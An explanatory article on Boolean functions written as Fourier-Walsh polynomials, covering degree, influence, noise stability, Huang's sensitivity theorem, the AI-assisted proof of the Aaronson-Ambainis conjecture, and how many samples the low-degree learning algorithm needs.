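# Boolean functions as polynomials: Fourier-Walsh expansions, degree, and how learners generalise to unseen inputs

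## How can every function on bits be written as a polynomial?

A Boolean function takes a string of bits and returns an answer, usually true or false. Examples include voting rules for two candidates, logic circuits with a single output wire, and classifiers that read a list of yes-or-no features. The analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science, studies these functions by rewriting them as polynomials in their input bits. Every function on bits, even one whose outputs are arbitrary real numbers, can be rewritten this way in exactly one way. The resulting polynomial is called the Fourier-Walsh expansion. Its degree, the number of bits in its largest term, helps determine how many examples some learning algorithms need. Several kinds of trained neural network also tend towards low degree on inputs that their training did not cover.

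Fourier-Walsh expansions are named partly after Joseph Walsh, who in 1923 described a family of functions that take only the values +1 and -1. Mathematicians then listed these functions in several different orders, most of them based on binary numerals, and Episkoposian (2026), in *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century*, shows that the choice of order affects which theorems hold. O'Donnell (2021), in the historical notes of a textbook on Boolean functions, finds that Bonami and Kiener, in the late 1960s, seem to have been the first to treat all bits alike and to sort the functions by how many bits each involves. That number is the function's degree, which is central to the learning results but seems to have drawn attention only about four decades after Walsh's paper. Researchers now use the expansion to study neural networks. For example, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026)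 builds on it to analyse transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### What a sample leaves open

Suppose a learner sees m different n-bit inputs, each labelled with the correct value of an unknown function, and must then predict the function's value on the remaining inputs. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes the usual formal version of this problem, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives random examples and outputs a hypothesis (a guess at the whole function), whose error is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh input. Valiant's model also assumes that the target function belongs to a class the learner knows in advance. Servedio gives one reason for such an assumption, which is that labels without any regularity, such as fresh coin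 tosses, would leave nothing to learn.

The problem remains even when the labels follow a fixed rule. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and a true-or-false function picks one of two answers for each string, so there are 2^(2^n) functions: 16 on two bits, 256 on three, and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, on seven. Each new labelled input rules out exactly half of the remaining functions, so after m different inputs 2^(2^n - m) are left, and all of them fit the sample. For any input outside the sample, these functions can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that input, which means half of them answer true there and half answer false. On three bits, for example, five labels leave eight functions, and on each of the three unseen inputs four of them answer true and four answer false.

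Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the same count for rules with any finite number of possible answers. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all the functions that fit the training data, every learner gets half of the unseen true-or-false answers right, so a learner that beats chance on some targets does worse than chance on others.

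Experience with earlier problems teaches a learner what kind of rule to expect only if the learner already assumes that problems resemble one another. Ebtekar and colleagues argue this by applying the same count to whole problems. They number the problems and treat the entire rule behind each one as a single very large label. The problems already solved are then a sample like any other, and they leave every possible rule for the next problem equally well represented.

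In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested how well learners could predict functions on seven bits after seeing their values on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a sample. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Neural networks trained on the same task did better when the target function was simple. Since they had the same sample, their advantage had to come from which of the fitting functions they tended to learn.

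So a learner needs some preference among functions that fit equally well. An old candidate is low polynomial degree, which favours a straight line through three points over a wiggly curve. Ebtekar and colleagues treat it as only a reasonable rule of thumb, and point out that it does very badly on a staircase function, which is simple to describe but needs a high degree. Applying this preference to functions on bits first requires a theorem showing that each such function has a degree.

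### Bits as +1 and -1

The algebra is simplest if false is the number +1 and true is the number -1. O'Donnell concedes that this convention is not natural from the standpoint of logic, but it turns exclusive-or, the operation that returns true when its two inputs differ, into multiplication. The product of two such numbers is -1 exactly when one of them is -1 and the other is +1.

The Boolean cube is the set of all 2^n strings of n bits in this coding. For n = 3, the strings are the eight corners of an ordinary cube centred on the origin.

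On the cube, a bit times itself is always 1. A term such as x1³x2² therefore equals x1 at every input, and any polynomial in the bits collapses to one in which no bit carries a power. Such a polynomial is multilinear. The terms it can contain are products of distinct bits, or monomials, and the empty product, the constant 1, counts as one of them. For three bits the full list is

1, x1, x2, x3, x1x2, x1x3, x2x3, x1x2x3.

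Each bit is either in a monomial or out of it, so n bits give 2^n monomials. That is also the number of inputs.

### Every function has an expansion

The proof that an expansion exists is a recipe for building one, and it starts with a polynomial that picks out a single input. Fix a string a = (a1, ..., an) on the cube and multiply together the n factors

(1 + a1x1)/2, (1 + a2x2)/2, ..., (1 + anxn)/2.

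Each factor equals 1 if x has the same bit as a in that position, and 0 if it has the opposite one. The product is therefore 1 at the input a and 0 at every other input, which is why O'Donnell calls it an indicator polynomial. To write any function f as a polynomial, we multiply the indicator polynomial of each string a by the number f(a) and add all 2^n results. The sum equals f at every input. Expanding the brackets produces only products of distinct bits, so the polynomial is multilinear. The same argument works for real-valued functions, because f(a) does not have to be +1 or -1.

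Take the AND of two bits, which is true only when both inputs are true. In the ±1 coding it equals -1 at (-1, -1) and +1 at the other three inputs, so the recipe gives

AND(x1, x2) = (1 + x1)(1 + x2)/4 + (1 - x1)(1 + x2)/4 + (1 + x1)(1 - x2)/4 - (1 - x1)(1 - x2)/4.

Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves

AND(x1, x2) = (1 + x1 + x2 - x1x2)/2.

As a check, at (-1, -1) the bracket is 1 - 1 - 1 - 1 = -2, and half of that is -1, which means true, as expected.

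### Only one expansion

Each function on the cube has only one multilinear polynomial, and the proof also gives a formula for its coefficients. Let χ_S be the monomial that is the product of the bits at the positions in a set S, and let "average" mean the plain average over all 2^n strings of the cube.

The product of two monomials is also a monomial, made of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two, because any bit they share is squared and drops out. For example, x1x2 times x2x3 is x1x3. Every monomial except the constant 1 averages to zero over all strings. Flipping one of its bits reverses its sign, so if we pair each string with the string that differs only in that bit, the monomial's two values in each pair cancel.

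So the average of χ_S times χ_T is 1 if S and T are the same set and 0 if they differ. This makes the monomials orthonormal, like the perpendicular unit arrows along the axes of a coordinate system.

Now suppose that f has been written, by whatever method, as a weighted sum of monomials. Multiply both sides by one particular χ_S and take the average. Every term on the right vanishes except the one for S, and what survives is its weight. Writing f̂(S) for that weight,

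f̂(S) = average of f(x) · χ_S(x).

This number is the Fourier coefficient of f on S. The right-hand side depends only on f and S, so any two expansions of f must have the same weights. O'Donnell also gives a shorter argument by counting dimensions. A function on the cube is a list of 2^n numbers, so these functions form a space of dimension 2^n. The 2^n monomials span that space, so they are a basis, and each function can be written as a combination of them in only one way.

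For a function that only takes the values +1 and -1, the coefficient has a plain reading. It is the share of inputs on which the function agrees with the monomial, minus the share on which it disagrees. The truth table of AND gives the coefficient on x1x2 directly:

| x1 | x2 | AND | x1x2 | AND times x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
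| -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |

The last column sums to -2, and dividing by four inputs gives -1/2, the same weight that the indicator polynomials produced.

Computing all 2^n coefficients this way, each as an average over 2^n inputs, takes about 2^(2n) steps. The standard fast Walsh-Hadamard transform reuses partial sums and needs n · 2^n additions and subtractions. For seven bits, that is 896 operations instead of about 16,000. Both methods need the whole truth table, which a learner with only a sample doesn't have.

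### Parseval's identity

Orthogonality has a second consequence. Square the expansion of f and average the result over the cube. All the products of two different monomials average to zero, and only the squares survive:

average of f(x)² = sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S.

This is Parseval's identity. If f is a true-or-false function, with values +1 and -1, the left side is 1, so the squared coefficients add up to 1. Each squared coefficient can then be treated as its monomial's share of the function, and adding the shares of monomials of the same size shows how much of the function is on one bit, on two bits, and so on. For AND of two bits, the four coefficients are each 1/2 in size, so their squares are each 1/4 and add up to 1.

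The coefficient on the constant monomial is the average of f, and the remaining squared coefficients add up to its variance. Influence, which measures how much the output depends on one bit, and noise stability, which measures how well the output survives random changes to the input, are also weighted sums of the squared coefficients. By Plancherel's theorem, a more general identity, the average of f times g equals the sum of the products of their corresponding coefficients. The project behind Reservoir's *Analysis of Boolean functions in Lean* includes a proof of this theorem checked by Lean, a proof-checking program.

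### Majority and parity

The majority of three bits returns whichever value occurs at least twice. Its expansion is

Maj(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2,

and all eight coefficients follow from counting agreements. Majority differs from x1 only when x2 and x3 both oppose x1, which happens on 2 of the 8 inputs. The coefficient on x1 is therefore 6/8 - 2/8 = 1/2, and by symmetry x2 and x3 get the same. For x1x2x3, the function and the monomial agree when all three bits are equal (2 inputs) and disagree on the other 6, so the coefficient is -1/2. The constant and the three two-bit monomials get zero. Flipping all three bits of an input reverses the majority but leaves those four monomials as they were, and the contributions of the two inputs cancel. Parseval's identity confirms that nothing is missing, since four coefficients of size 1/2 already use up the whole.

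Each of the first three terms moves the result toward one voter's choice. The last term corrects their sum, which is 3/2 for a unanimous vote for 1 and 1/2 for a two-to-one vote for 1. Subtracting half of x1x2x3 brings both to 1.

Parity is the extreme case. The parity of k bits is true when an odd number of them are true, and in the ±1 coding that is simply the product

x1x2 ... xk.

The parity of k bits is already a monomial, so one coefficient equals 1 and all the others are zero, including those on every smaller monomial. A learner that looks at only k - 1 of the relevant bits therefore finds no correlation with the answer, which makes parities the standard hard case for learning methods that build up a function from small pieces.

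### Degree

The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest monomial with a nonzero coefficient. It is well defined because the expansion is unique. A constant has degree 0, and a function that copies one input bit has degree 1. The AND of two bits has degree 2, the majority of three bits has degree 3, and a parity of k bits has degree k. Adding a constant to a non-constant function, or multiplying it by a nonzero constant, does not change its degree.

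A function that depends on only k of its n bits has degree at most k, because the other bits don't appear in its expansion. A broader statement, which O'Donnell sets as an exercise, is that a function has degree at most d exactly when it is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on at most d bits. A low-degree function can still depend on many bits overall, because the sum can include many such functions.

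Most functions on n bits have degree n, the highest possible. The coefficient on the product of all n bits is zero only if the function agrees with the full parity on exactly half of the inputs. On two bits, 6 of the 16 true-or-false functions satisfy this (the two constants, the two bits and their negations), and the other 10 have degree 2. On seven bits, only about 7 per cent of functions have degree below 7. A learner that prefers low degree therefore favours a small minority of the functions that count equally in the counting argument, and how well it does depends on whether the target is in that minority.

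### The same function in other codings

Computer scientists more often write false as 0 and true as 1. If b is a bit in that coding, the matching ±1 bit is x = 1 - 2b. Let p be the Fourier-Walsh expansion of a true-or-false function. Substituting for each input bit, and converting the output as well, turns p into

q(b1, ..., bn) = 1/2 - p(1 - 2b1, ..., 1 - 2bn)/2,

which is the function's only multilinear polynomial in the 0/1 coding. For AND the four terms of p collapse into the single term b1b2.

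Switching from the ±1 coding to the 0/1 coding does not change a function's degree. A monomial of d bits becomes the product of the same d bits with weight (-2)^d, plus products of fewer of those bits, and no other monomial of degree d or less can cancel that leading product. The set of non-zero coefficients, however, can change greatly. The AND of n bits has 2^n non-zero coefficients in the ±1 coding (for n of at least 2) and one in the 0/1 coding. The parity of k bits has one in the ±1 coding and 2^k - 1 in the 0/1 coding. So saying that a function "has few terms" means little unless the coding is specified.

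That robustness is lost when we replace real arithmetic with arithmetic on 0/1 bits modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Addition is then exclusive-or and multiplication is AND, and every true-or-false function again has exactly one multilinear polynomial. To find it, O'Donnell starts from the 0/1 polynomial over the reals, whose coefficients are always whole numbers. He then replaces each coefficient with its remainder on division by 2, which removes the terms with even coefficients.

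| Function | Bits as ±1, real arithmetic | Bits as 0/1, real arithmetic | Bits as 0/1, modulo 2 | Real degree | Degree modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two bits | (1 + x1 + x2 - x1x2)/2 | b1b2 | b1b2 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority of three | (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2 | b1b2 + b1b3 + b2b3 - 2b1b2b3 | b1b2 + b1b3 + b2b3 | 3 | 2 |
| Parity of three | x1x2x3 | b1 + b2 + b3 - 2(b1b2 + b1b3 + b2b3) + 4b1b2b3 | b1 + b2 + b3 | 3 | 1 |

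Removing terms can lower the degree but never raise it, so the degree modulo 2 is at most the real degree. The two are equal for AND at every n. The gap is widest for the parity of all n bits, which has real degree n, the highest possible, but degree 1 modulo 2. Modulo 2, parities are the linear functions, the simplest ones after the constants. In the neural network literature, "degree" alone normally means the real degree.

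The choice between real and modulo 2 arithmetic affects what a learner predicts. Suppose a learner sees two-bit inputs in the 0/1 coding, with (0, 0) labelled 0 and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) labelled 1, but does not see (1, 1). No constant fits this sample, and in either arithmetic the only polynomial of degree 1 that fits is b1 + b2. Over the reals, it equals 2 at (1, 1), which rounds to 1 as the nearer of 0 and 1, so the learner has found the OR function. Modulo 2, it equals 0 there, so the learner has found exclusive-or.

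## What does the degree of a function say about its behaviour?

A function's degree describes its formula, but a learner is judged on the function's values. The squared Fourier coefficients connect the two, because they also determine how much the output changes when some of the input bits change.

### Flipping one bit

The influence of bit i on a function f is the sum of the squared coefficients of all monomials that contain that bit:

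Inf_i(f) = sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i.

For a true-or-false function f, the influence of bit i is the probability that flipping that bit of a random input changes the answer. Subtracting from f the same function with bit i flipped cancels the monomials without the bit and doubles those with it, because the flip reverses their sign. By Parseval's identity, the average squared difference is therefore four times the sum of the squared coefficients of the monomials containing bit i, which is four times the influence. If f takes only the values +1 and -1, the squared difference is 4 where the flip changes the answer and 0 elsewhere, so the influence is the share of inputs where the answer changes. *Fourier Entropy Bounds via Approximations* (2026) credits the formula to a 1988 paper by Kahn, Kalai and Linial.

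In the majority of three bits, x1 appears in two monomials with coefficients 1/2 and -1/2, so its influence is (1/2)² + (-1/2)² = 1/2. This matches the voting interpretation, since one voter decides the result when the other two disagree, which happens half of the time.

Adding up the influences of all bits counts each monomial once for every bit it contains. This gives the total influence,

I(f) = sum of |S| · f̂(S)² over all sets S,

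where |S| is the number of bits in S. For a true-or-false function it is also the average sensitivity, meaning the average number of single-bit flips that would change the answer. A function that copies one bit has total influence 1, the majority of three has 3/2, and the parity of k bits has k, since every flip reverses a parity.

The squared coefficients of a true-or-false function add up to 1, and in a function of degree d no monomial has more than d bits. Its total influence, which is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs, is therefore at most d. For a degree-3 function on a million bits, that average is at most three.

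### Changing many bits at random

Noise stability measures how consistent a function's output stays when every input bit is subject to random error. Draw a random input x, and build a second input y by keeping each bit of x with probability ρ and otherwise replacing it with a fresh random bit. A fresh bit matches the old one half the time, so each bit flips with probability (1 - ρ)/2. The noise stability of f at ρ is the average of f(x) · f(y). For a true-or-false function, it is 1 if the answer never changes and 0 if the two answers agree half the time.

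To turn this into a formula, expand both f(x) and f(y) into monomials and look at the average of χ_S(x) · χ_T(y) for each pair of sets. If some bit lies in only one of the two sets, its factor averages to zero independently of the rest and the whole term vanishes. If S and T are the same set, the product splits into one factor x_i · y_i for each bit in the set. That factor is 1 when the noise kept the bit and 0 on average when the noise replaced it, so its average is ρ. What remains is

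Stab_ρ(f) = sum of ρ^|S| · f̂(S)² over all sets S.

Each squared coefficient at degree j shrinks by the factor ρ^j. The table uses ρ = 0.9, so each bit flips with a probability of 5 per cent. The last column is (1 + Stab)/2, the probability that the function's output stays the same.

| Function | Total influence | Noise stability | At ρ = 0.9 | Answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | ρ | 0.900 | 95% |
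| Majority of 3 | 3/2 | 3ρ/4 + ρ³/4 | 0.857 | 93% |
| Parity of 3 | 3 | ρ³ | 0.729 | 86% |
| Parity of 10 | 10 | ρ^10 | 0.349 | 67% |
| Parity of 50 | 50 | ρ^50 | 0.005 | 50% |

With 50 bits, an error rate of one in twenty turns a parity into a coin toss.

A true-or-false function of degree d has noise stability at least ρ^d, and parities of d bits have exactly this stability. Low degree therefore guarantees robustness, while a high-degree function may or may not be fragile. For example, the AND of ten bits has the maximum degree, 10, but each bit affects the output only when the other nine are all true, which happens on one input in 512. The function's total influence is therefore 10/512, or about 0.02.

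### High degree, low weight

AND is almost always false, but majority is perfectly balanced and has the same property. For an odd number n of bits, majority has degree n, but most of its weight (the sum of its squared coefficients) is at much lower degrees. On 101 bits, counting agreements gives a weight of about 0.64 at degree 1, 0.11 at degree 3 and 0.05 at degree 5, with none at even degrees. The single monomial of degree 101 has about 0.6 per cent of the weight.

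As the number of voters grows, the majority function's weight at degree 1 tends to 2/π, about 0.637, and roughly a tenth of its weight lies above degree 25. Its noise stability tends to (2/π) · arcsin ρ, which is 0.71 at ρ = 0.9. So if 5 per cent of ballots in a large election are misread at random, the result stays the same about 86 per cent of the time, whereas the parity of the same ballots would be unpredictable.

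Majority is a linear threshold function: it compares a weighted sum of the bits with a fixed threshold. In *A Robust Khintchine Inequality, and Algorithms for Computing Optimal Constants*, De, Diakonikolas and Servedio recall a 1994 result that every such function has at least half of its weight at degrees 0 and 1. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that the minimum is 2/π, the value majority approaches as the number of bits grows. De and colleagues improved the lower bound of one half, and *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality and an Improved Bound* (2026) improves it further.

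A learner that only needs to be approximately right can ignore high-degree monomials if their total weight is small. Suppose we delete every monomial above degree d from a function f with values ±1, call what is left p, and predict f with the sign of p. By Parseval's identity, the average of (f - p)² equals the deleted weight. Wherever the prediction is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1, so the share of wrong predictions is at most the deleted weight. For majority with many voters, this means that the sign of a polynomial of degree 25 is wrong on at most about a tenth of inputs. The bound can be very loose. The degree-1 part of majority is a positive multiple of the sum of the bits, so its sign is exactly the majority. For a parity of k bits, the method fails completely when d is less than k, because the deletion leaves nothing.

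Total influence also limits the weight at high degrees. Each unit of weight at degree t or above adds at least t to the total influence, so a function with total influence I has at most I/t of its weight there. A bound on the total influence, or average sensitivity, of a class of functions therefore also bounds the error in approximating them with low-degree polynomials.

### How many bits a low-degree function can use

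A Boolean function of low exact degree can depend on only a few bits, however long the input is. Nisan and Szegedy found the first bound of this kind in the early 1990s, and the proof is short.

A polynomial of degree k that is not zero everywhere on the cube is non-zero on at least a fraction 1/2^k of all inputs. To prove this, we choose one of its monomials of degree k. However we fix the bits outside that monomial, no other term can cancel it, so what remains is a function of k bits that is not identically zero. At least one of the 2^k settings of those bits therefore gives a non-zero value.

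Let f be a true-or-false function of degree d that depends on bit i. The monomials containing x_i, with x_i divided out, form a polynomial of degree at most d - 1. This polynomial is non-zero exactly where flipping bit i changes the answer, so the influence of bit i is at least 1/2^(d-1). The influences of all the bits add up to at most d, so f depends on at most d · 2^(d-1) bits.

For degree 1 the bound is one bit, so the only true-or-false functions of degree 1 are single bits and their negations. For degree 2 it is four bits, and this function uses all four:

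f = (x1x3 + x2x3 + x1x4 - x2x4)/2.

Here the output is x1x3 when x1 and x2 are equal and x1x4 when they differ. Each of the four bits has influence 1/2, so the total influence is 2, the highest that a Boolean function of degree 2 can have.

Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks removed the factor d in 2020, and Wellens then lowered the constant, so the best bound for large d is about 4.4 · 2^d bits. The older bound is still smaller up to degree 8. The constant cannot fall below 1.5, because some functions of degree d depend on nearly 1.5 · 2^d bits.

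The degree also limits the number of monomials. Every coefficient of a true-or-false function of degree d is a whole multiple of 1/2^(d-1), so each non-zero one contributes at least 1/2^(2d-2) to the total weight of 1. There are therefore at most 2^(2d-2) non-zero coefficients, as *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) notes. The switch function has exactly four, the maximum for degree 2.

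A true-or-false target of low degree always depends on few inputs, but a target that is only close to a low-degree polynomial may depend on many. For example, majority has most of its Fourier weight at degree 1 and depends on every input.

### The sensitivity theorem

The AND of ten bits has a tiny average sensitivity, but when all ten bits are true, flipping any one of them changes the answer. The sensitivity of a function, without "average", is the largest number of such flips at any single input, which for this AND is 10. In 2019 Hao Huang proved that the sensitivity of every Boolean function is at least the square root of its degree. Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, traces the question to Nisan and Szegedy in 1989 and calls it one of the most frustrating open problems in the field. Huang's result implies that sensitivity and several other measures of complexity, including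 degree and the number of input bits an algorithm must read, are each at most a fixed power of any other.

High exact degree does then force fragility, but only at one or more inputs, which may be extremely rare.

Huang's proof starts with a function of degree d and fixes every bit outside one of its largest monomials. This leaves a function of d bits that still has degree d and is no more sensitive than the original. Let g be the product of this new function and the parity of all d bits. The average of g is the coefficient on the largest monomial, which is not zero, so g takes one of its two values on more than half of the inputs. Call those inputs marked. Flipping one bit always reverses the parity, so the new function takes different values on any two marked inputs that differ in a single bit. It remains to show that some marked input has at least √d marked neighbours.

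Huang showed that if more than half of the corners of a d-dimensional cube are marked, some marked corner has at least √d marked neighbours. He assigned +1 or -1 to every edge of the cube, choosing the signs to give a 2^d by 2^d matrix whose square is d times the identity matrix. Half of its eigenvalues are then √d, and the eigenvectors for √d form a space of dimension 2^(d-1). Fewer than 2^(d-1) corners are unmarked, so some non-zero eigenvector in this space is zero at all of them. At the corner where this eigenvector's entry is largest in absolute value, √d times the entry equals a signed sum of the entries at the marked neighbours. None of those entries is larger in absolute value, so there must be at least √d of them.

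The upper limit on sensitivity for a given degree is less settled. According to Epoch AI's *Sensitivity versus Degree for Boolean Multilinear Polynomials*, sensitivity is at most about 0.83 times the square of the degree, while in the best known construction it grows as the degree to the power 1.63. This upper limit holds only for the real degree, since the parity of n bits has sensitivity n but degree 1 modulo 2. Huang's lower limit holds for both degrees, because the degree modulo 2 is never larger than the real degree.

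### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

The bound on relevant bits fails once outputs can take values between true and false. The average of n bits, (x1 + ... + xn)/n, has degree 1 but depends on every bit. Each bit has an influence of only 1/n², and the variance is only 1/n. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that every bit can have little influence on a bounded low-degree polynomial only if the polynomial's variance is small. Precisely, they conjectured that if a polynomial of degree d has values between 0 and 1 and variance v, then some bit has influence at least a fixed power of v/d.

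The hard part of that bound is that it does not depend on the number of bits n. Every monomial except the constant contains at least one bit, so the total influence is at least v, and some bit must have influence at least v/n, which is very small for long inputs. The bound also needs the limits on the output. Without them, (x1 + ... + xn)/√n would be a counterexample, because it has degree 1 and variance 1, but each bit has influence only 1/n. For functions with only two output values, O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio had already found an inequality in 2005 that guarantees an influential bit.

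The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on 6 November 2026. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of the run. Lean accepted that proof and later a stronger version. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives the final bound as an influence of about 1/d^6 when the variance is constant. PSI defines influence as the average squared change in the output, which is four times the sum of squared coefficients, but the factor of four does not affect the exponent. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, have rewritten the argument for human readers in four main steps, with weaker exponents for the sake of clarity.

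One consequence is a way to predict the value of such a polynomial on most inputs while reading few bits. The procedure reads a bit with large influence, which leaves a polynomial of the same kind in the remaining bits, and repeats until that polynomial is nearly constant. It stops soon because the total influence starts at no more than d/4 (a quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4), and reading a bit lowers the total, on average, by that bit's influence. If every bit read has influence at least τ, the procedure reads at most d/(4τ) bits on average, which is a fixed power of d for any given accuracy.

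Aaronson and Ambainis wanted the theorem because it lets an ordinary algorithm estimate a quantum algorithm's acceptance probability on most inputs with only polynomially more queries. The theorem applies because Beals and colleagues had shown in 1998 that if a quantum algorithm queries its input T times, its acceptance probability is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Aaronson stresses that the conclusion is narrow. It concerns yes-or-no questions about random inputs and does not affect Shor's factoring algorithm, which depends on a rare repeating pattern.

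### Signs of polynomials, and a broken square root

A classifier often computes a polynomial and outputs only its sign. The resulting function is called a polynomial threshold function, and its exact degree can be far higher than that of the polynomial. Majority, for example, is the sign of a polynomial of degree 1 but has degree n. The bound of d on total influence does not apply when d is the degree of the polynomial whose sign is taken. The total influence of majority is about 0.8 · √n, or 8 on 101 bits.

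Gotsman and Linial conjectured in the 1990s that the sign of a degree-d polynomial has the highest possible average sensitivity when it changes sign at the d places nearest an even split of the bits. Others later refuted that exact claim, but the weaker claim that the average sensitivity is at most a constant times d · √n stayed open. *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture* (Kane, 2012) came close for fixed d, proving a bound of √n times a power of log n whose exponent grows with d.

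Grebennikov (2026), *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI used an internal model to prove the d · √n bound. Together with the I/t rule, this bound means that the sign of a degree-d polynomial has little weight at degrees much above d · √n.

Grebennikov had just published a related bound, which GPT-6 Pro found and he checked and rewrote. It limits the average sensitivity of functions that are true wherever a degree-d polynomial is non-zero to about 2.5 · d · √n, within a factor of about 1.6 of the best possible. The proof treats multiplication by a function f as a large matrix acting on monomials, whose entries are the Fourier coefficients of f. If f is a ratio of two degree-d polynomials, the block that maps monomials of at most j bits to monomials of more than j bits has low rank. This limits the block's total squared weight, and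 adding up the blocks for every j bounds the total influence. According to Grebennikov, OpenAI's proof uses roughly similar ideas and several additional ones.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists two more results on degree and sensitivity from the same release. One gives a "superquadratic separation" of sensitivity and block sensitivity. Block sensitivity counts separate groups of bits, rather than single bits, whose flip changes the answer. The result means that block sensitivity can grow faster than the square of sensitivity, while the sensitivity theorem limits its growth to the fourth power.

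The other is titled "Boolean functions violate the square-root degree bound by arbitrary factors". The title fits a conjecture by Gopalan and Servedio from around 2009, recorded in *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), that the n coefficients on single bits add up to at most the square root of the degree. It cannot refer to Huang's square-root bound, which is a theorem. The sum of these coefficients is the average of f(x) · (x1 + ... + xn), so it measures how closely a voting rule follows the margin of the vote. For majority on d bits it is about 0.8 · √d, which is within the bound. It never exceeds the total influence, which is at most the degree. *An inequality for the Fourier spectrum of parity decision trees* (2015) gives the conjecture with an unspecified constant in front of √d. If this is the bound in question, OpenAI's result rules out every such constant, and some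 low-degree functions follow the margin much more closely than a majority of d bits does.

Lean has checked only some of the results in OpenAI's release, so being included in it doesn't show that any of these three has a machine-checked proof. PSI, by contrast, published a complete Lean proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem.

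## How many samples does it take to learn a low-degree function?

A function of degree d has no monomials with more than d bits, so a learner that knows d only has to find the weights of the smaller ones. Their number is

D = 1 + n + n(n - 1)/2 + ... ,

where the last term counts the sets of exactly d bits. For n = 100, D is 5,051 at degree 2 and 166,751 at degree 3, while the cube has 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30. For a fixed degree, D grows in proportion to n^d.

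### The low-degree algorithm

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, gave what is now called the low-degree algorithm, the standard method for finding these weights. The learner receives m inputs drawn uniformly at random from the cube, and the value of a true-or-false function f on each.

1. For every set S of at most d bits, compute the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over the sample. Call it a_S.
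2. Add up the monomials with these weights, which gives the polynomial g(x) = sum of a_S · χ_S(x).
3. On a new input x, predict the sign of g(x).

The first step works because the Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the average of the same product over the whole cube, so the average over a random sample estimates it.

To bound the error, look at the coefficients of f - g. On a set S of at most d bits the coefficient is f̂(S) - a_S, and on a larger set it is f̂(S), because g has no monomials of that size. Parseval's identity then gives

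average of (f - g)² = sum of (f̂(S) - a_S)² over small S + sum of f̂(S)² over large S.

The first sum is the estimation error, and the second is the weight of f above degree d. Their total is the average of (f - g)². As with the truncated polynomials earlier, the share of wrong predictions is at most this average. More samples reduce only the estimation error.

Each a_S is an average of m independent values of +1 or -1, so its expected squared error is at most 1/m. The expected estimation error over all D estimates is therefore at most D/m, and m = D/ε samples keep it to at most ε. With n = 100 and ε = 5 per cent, that is about 101,000 samples at degree 2 and 3.3 million at degree 3.

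These figures hold on average over samples, and a guarantee for nearly every sample costs somewhat more. By the Chernoff bound, a single estimate is off by more than b with probability at most 2 · exp(-m b²/2). Adding up this probability over all D estimates shows that

m = (2D/ε) · ln(2D/δ)

samples keep the estimation error below ε with probability at least 1 - δ. For degree 2, n = 100, ε = 5 per cent and δ = 1 per cent, the formula gives 2.8 million.

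The actual error can be far below the bound. Suppose the target is the majority of three of the 100 input bits, and the learner sets d = 1 and draws 2,000 samples. A quarter of the target's weight lies at degree 3, and D/m is about 5 per cent, so the bound on the error rate is about 30 per cent. But the degree-1 part of the majority always has absolute value at least 1/2, while the combined sampling error of the 101 estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.22 at a typical input. The learner therefore predicts the wrong sign on only about 1 per cent of inputs.

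### Why a sample can determine the function

A sample of an arbitrary function doesn't constrain its values on unseen inputs, by the earlier counting argument. A limit on the degree does constrain them, because two different polynomials of degree at most d disagree on at least a fraction 1/2^d of the cube. Their difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d, which is non-zero on at least that fraction of inputs, as in the proof of Nisan and Szegedy's bound. If the target has degree at most 2, a wrong candidate of degree at most 2 therefore disagrees with it on at least a quarter of all inputs, and the chance that they match on 100 random inputs is at most 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10^13.

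There are infinitely many candidates when the weights can be any real numbers, so *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) counts dimensions instead. The polynomials of degree at most d that equal zero on the whole sample form a space, which has dimension D before sampling. As long as this space contains a non-zero polynomial, the next random input has at least a 1/2^d chance of making that polynomial non-zero, which lowers the dimension by one. After at most 2^d · D samples on average, only the zero polynomial is left. Any two polynomials of degree at most d that agree on the sample are then identical, so the learner can find the target exactly by solving linear equations for its coefficients. For 100 bits and degree 2, this takes at most about 20,000 samples on average.

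If the learner can choose the inputs, D of them are enough, and no smaller number works for every target. The learner can use the inputs with at most d bits equal to -1. For degree 1, these are the string of all +1s and the n strings that differ from it in one bit. Flipping a bit changes the output by twice that bit's coefficient.

Solving equations takes fewer samples here than averaging and leaves no error, but it requires the target to have no weight above degree d. A small amount of higher-degree weight usually leaves the equations without a solution, whereas with averaging it increases the error bound only by that amount.

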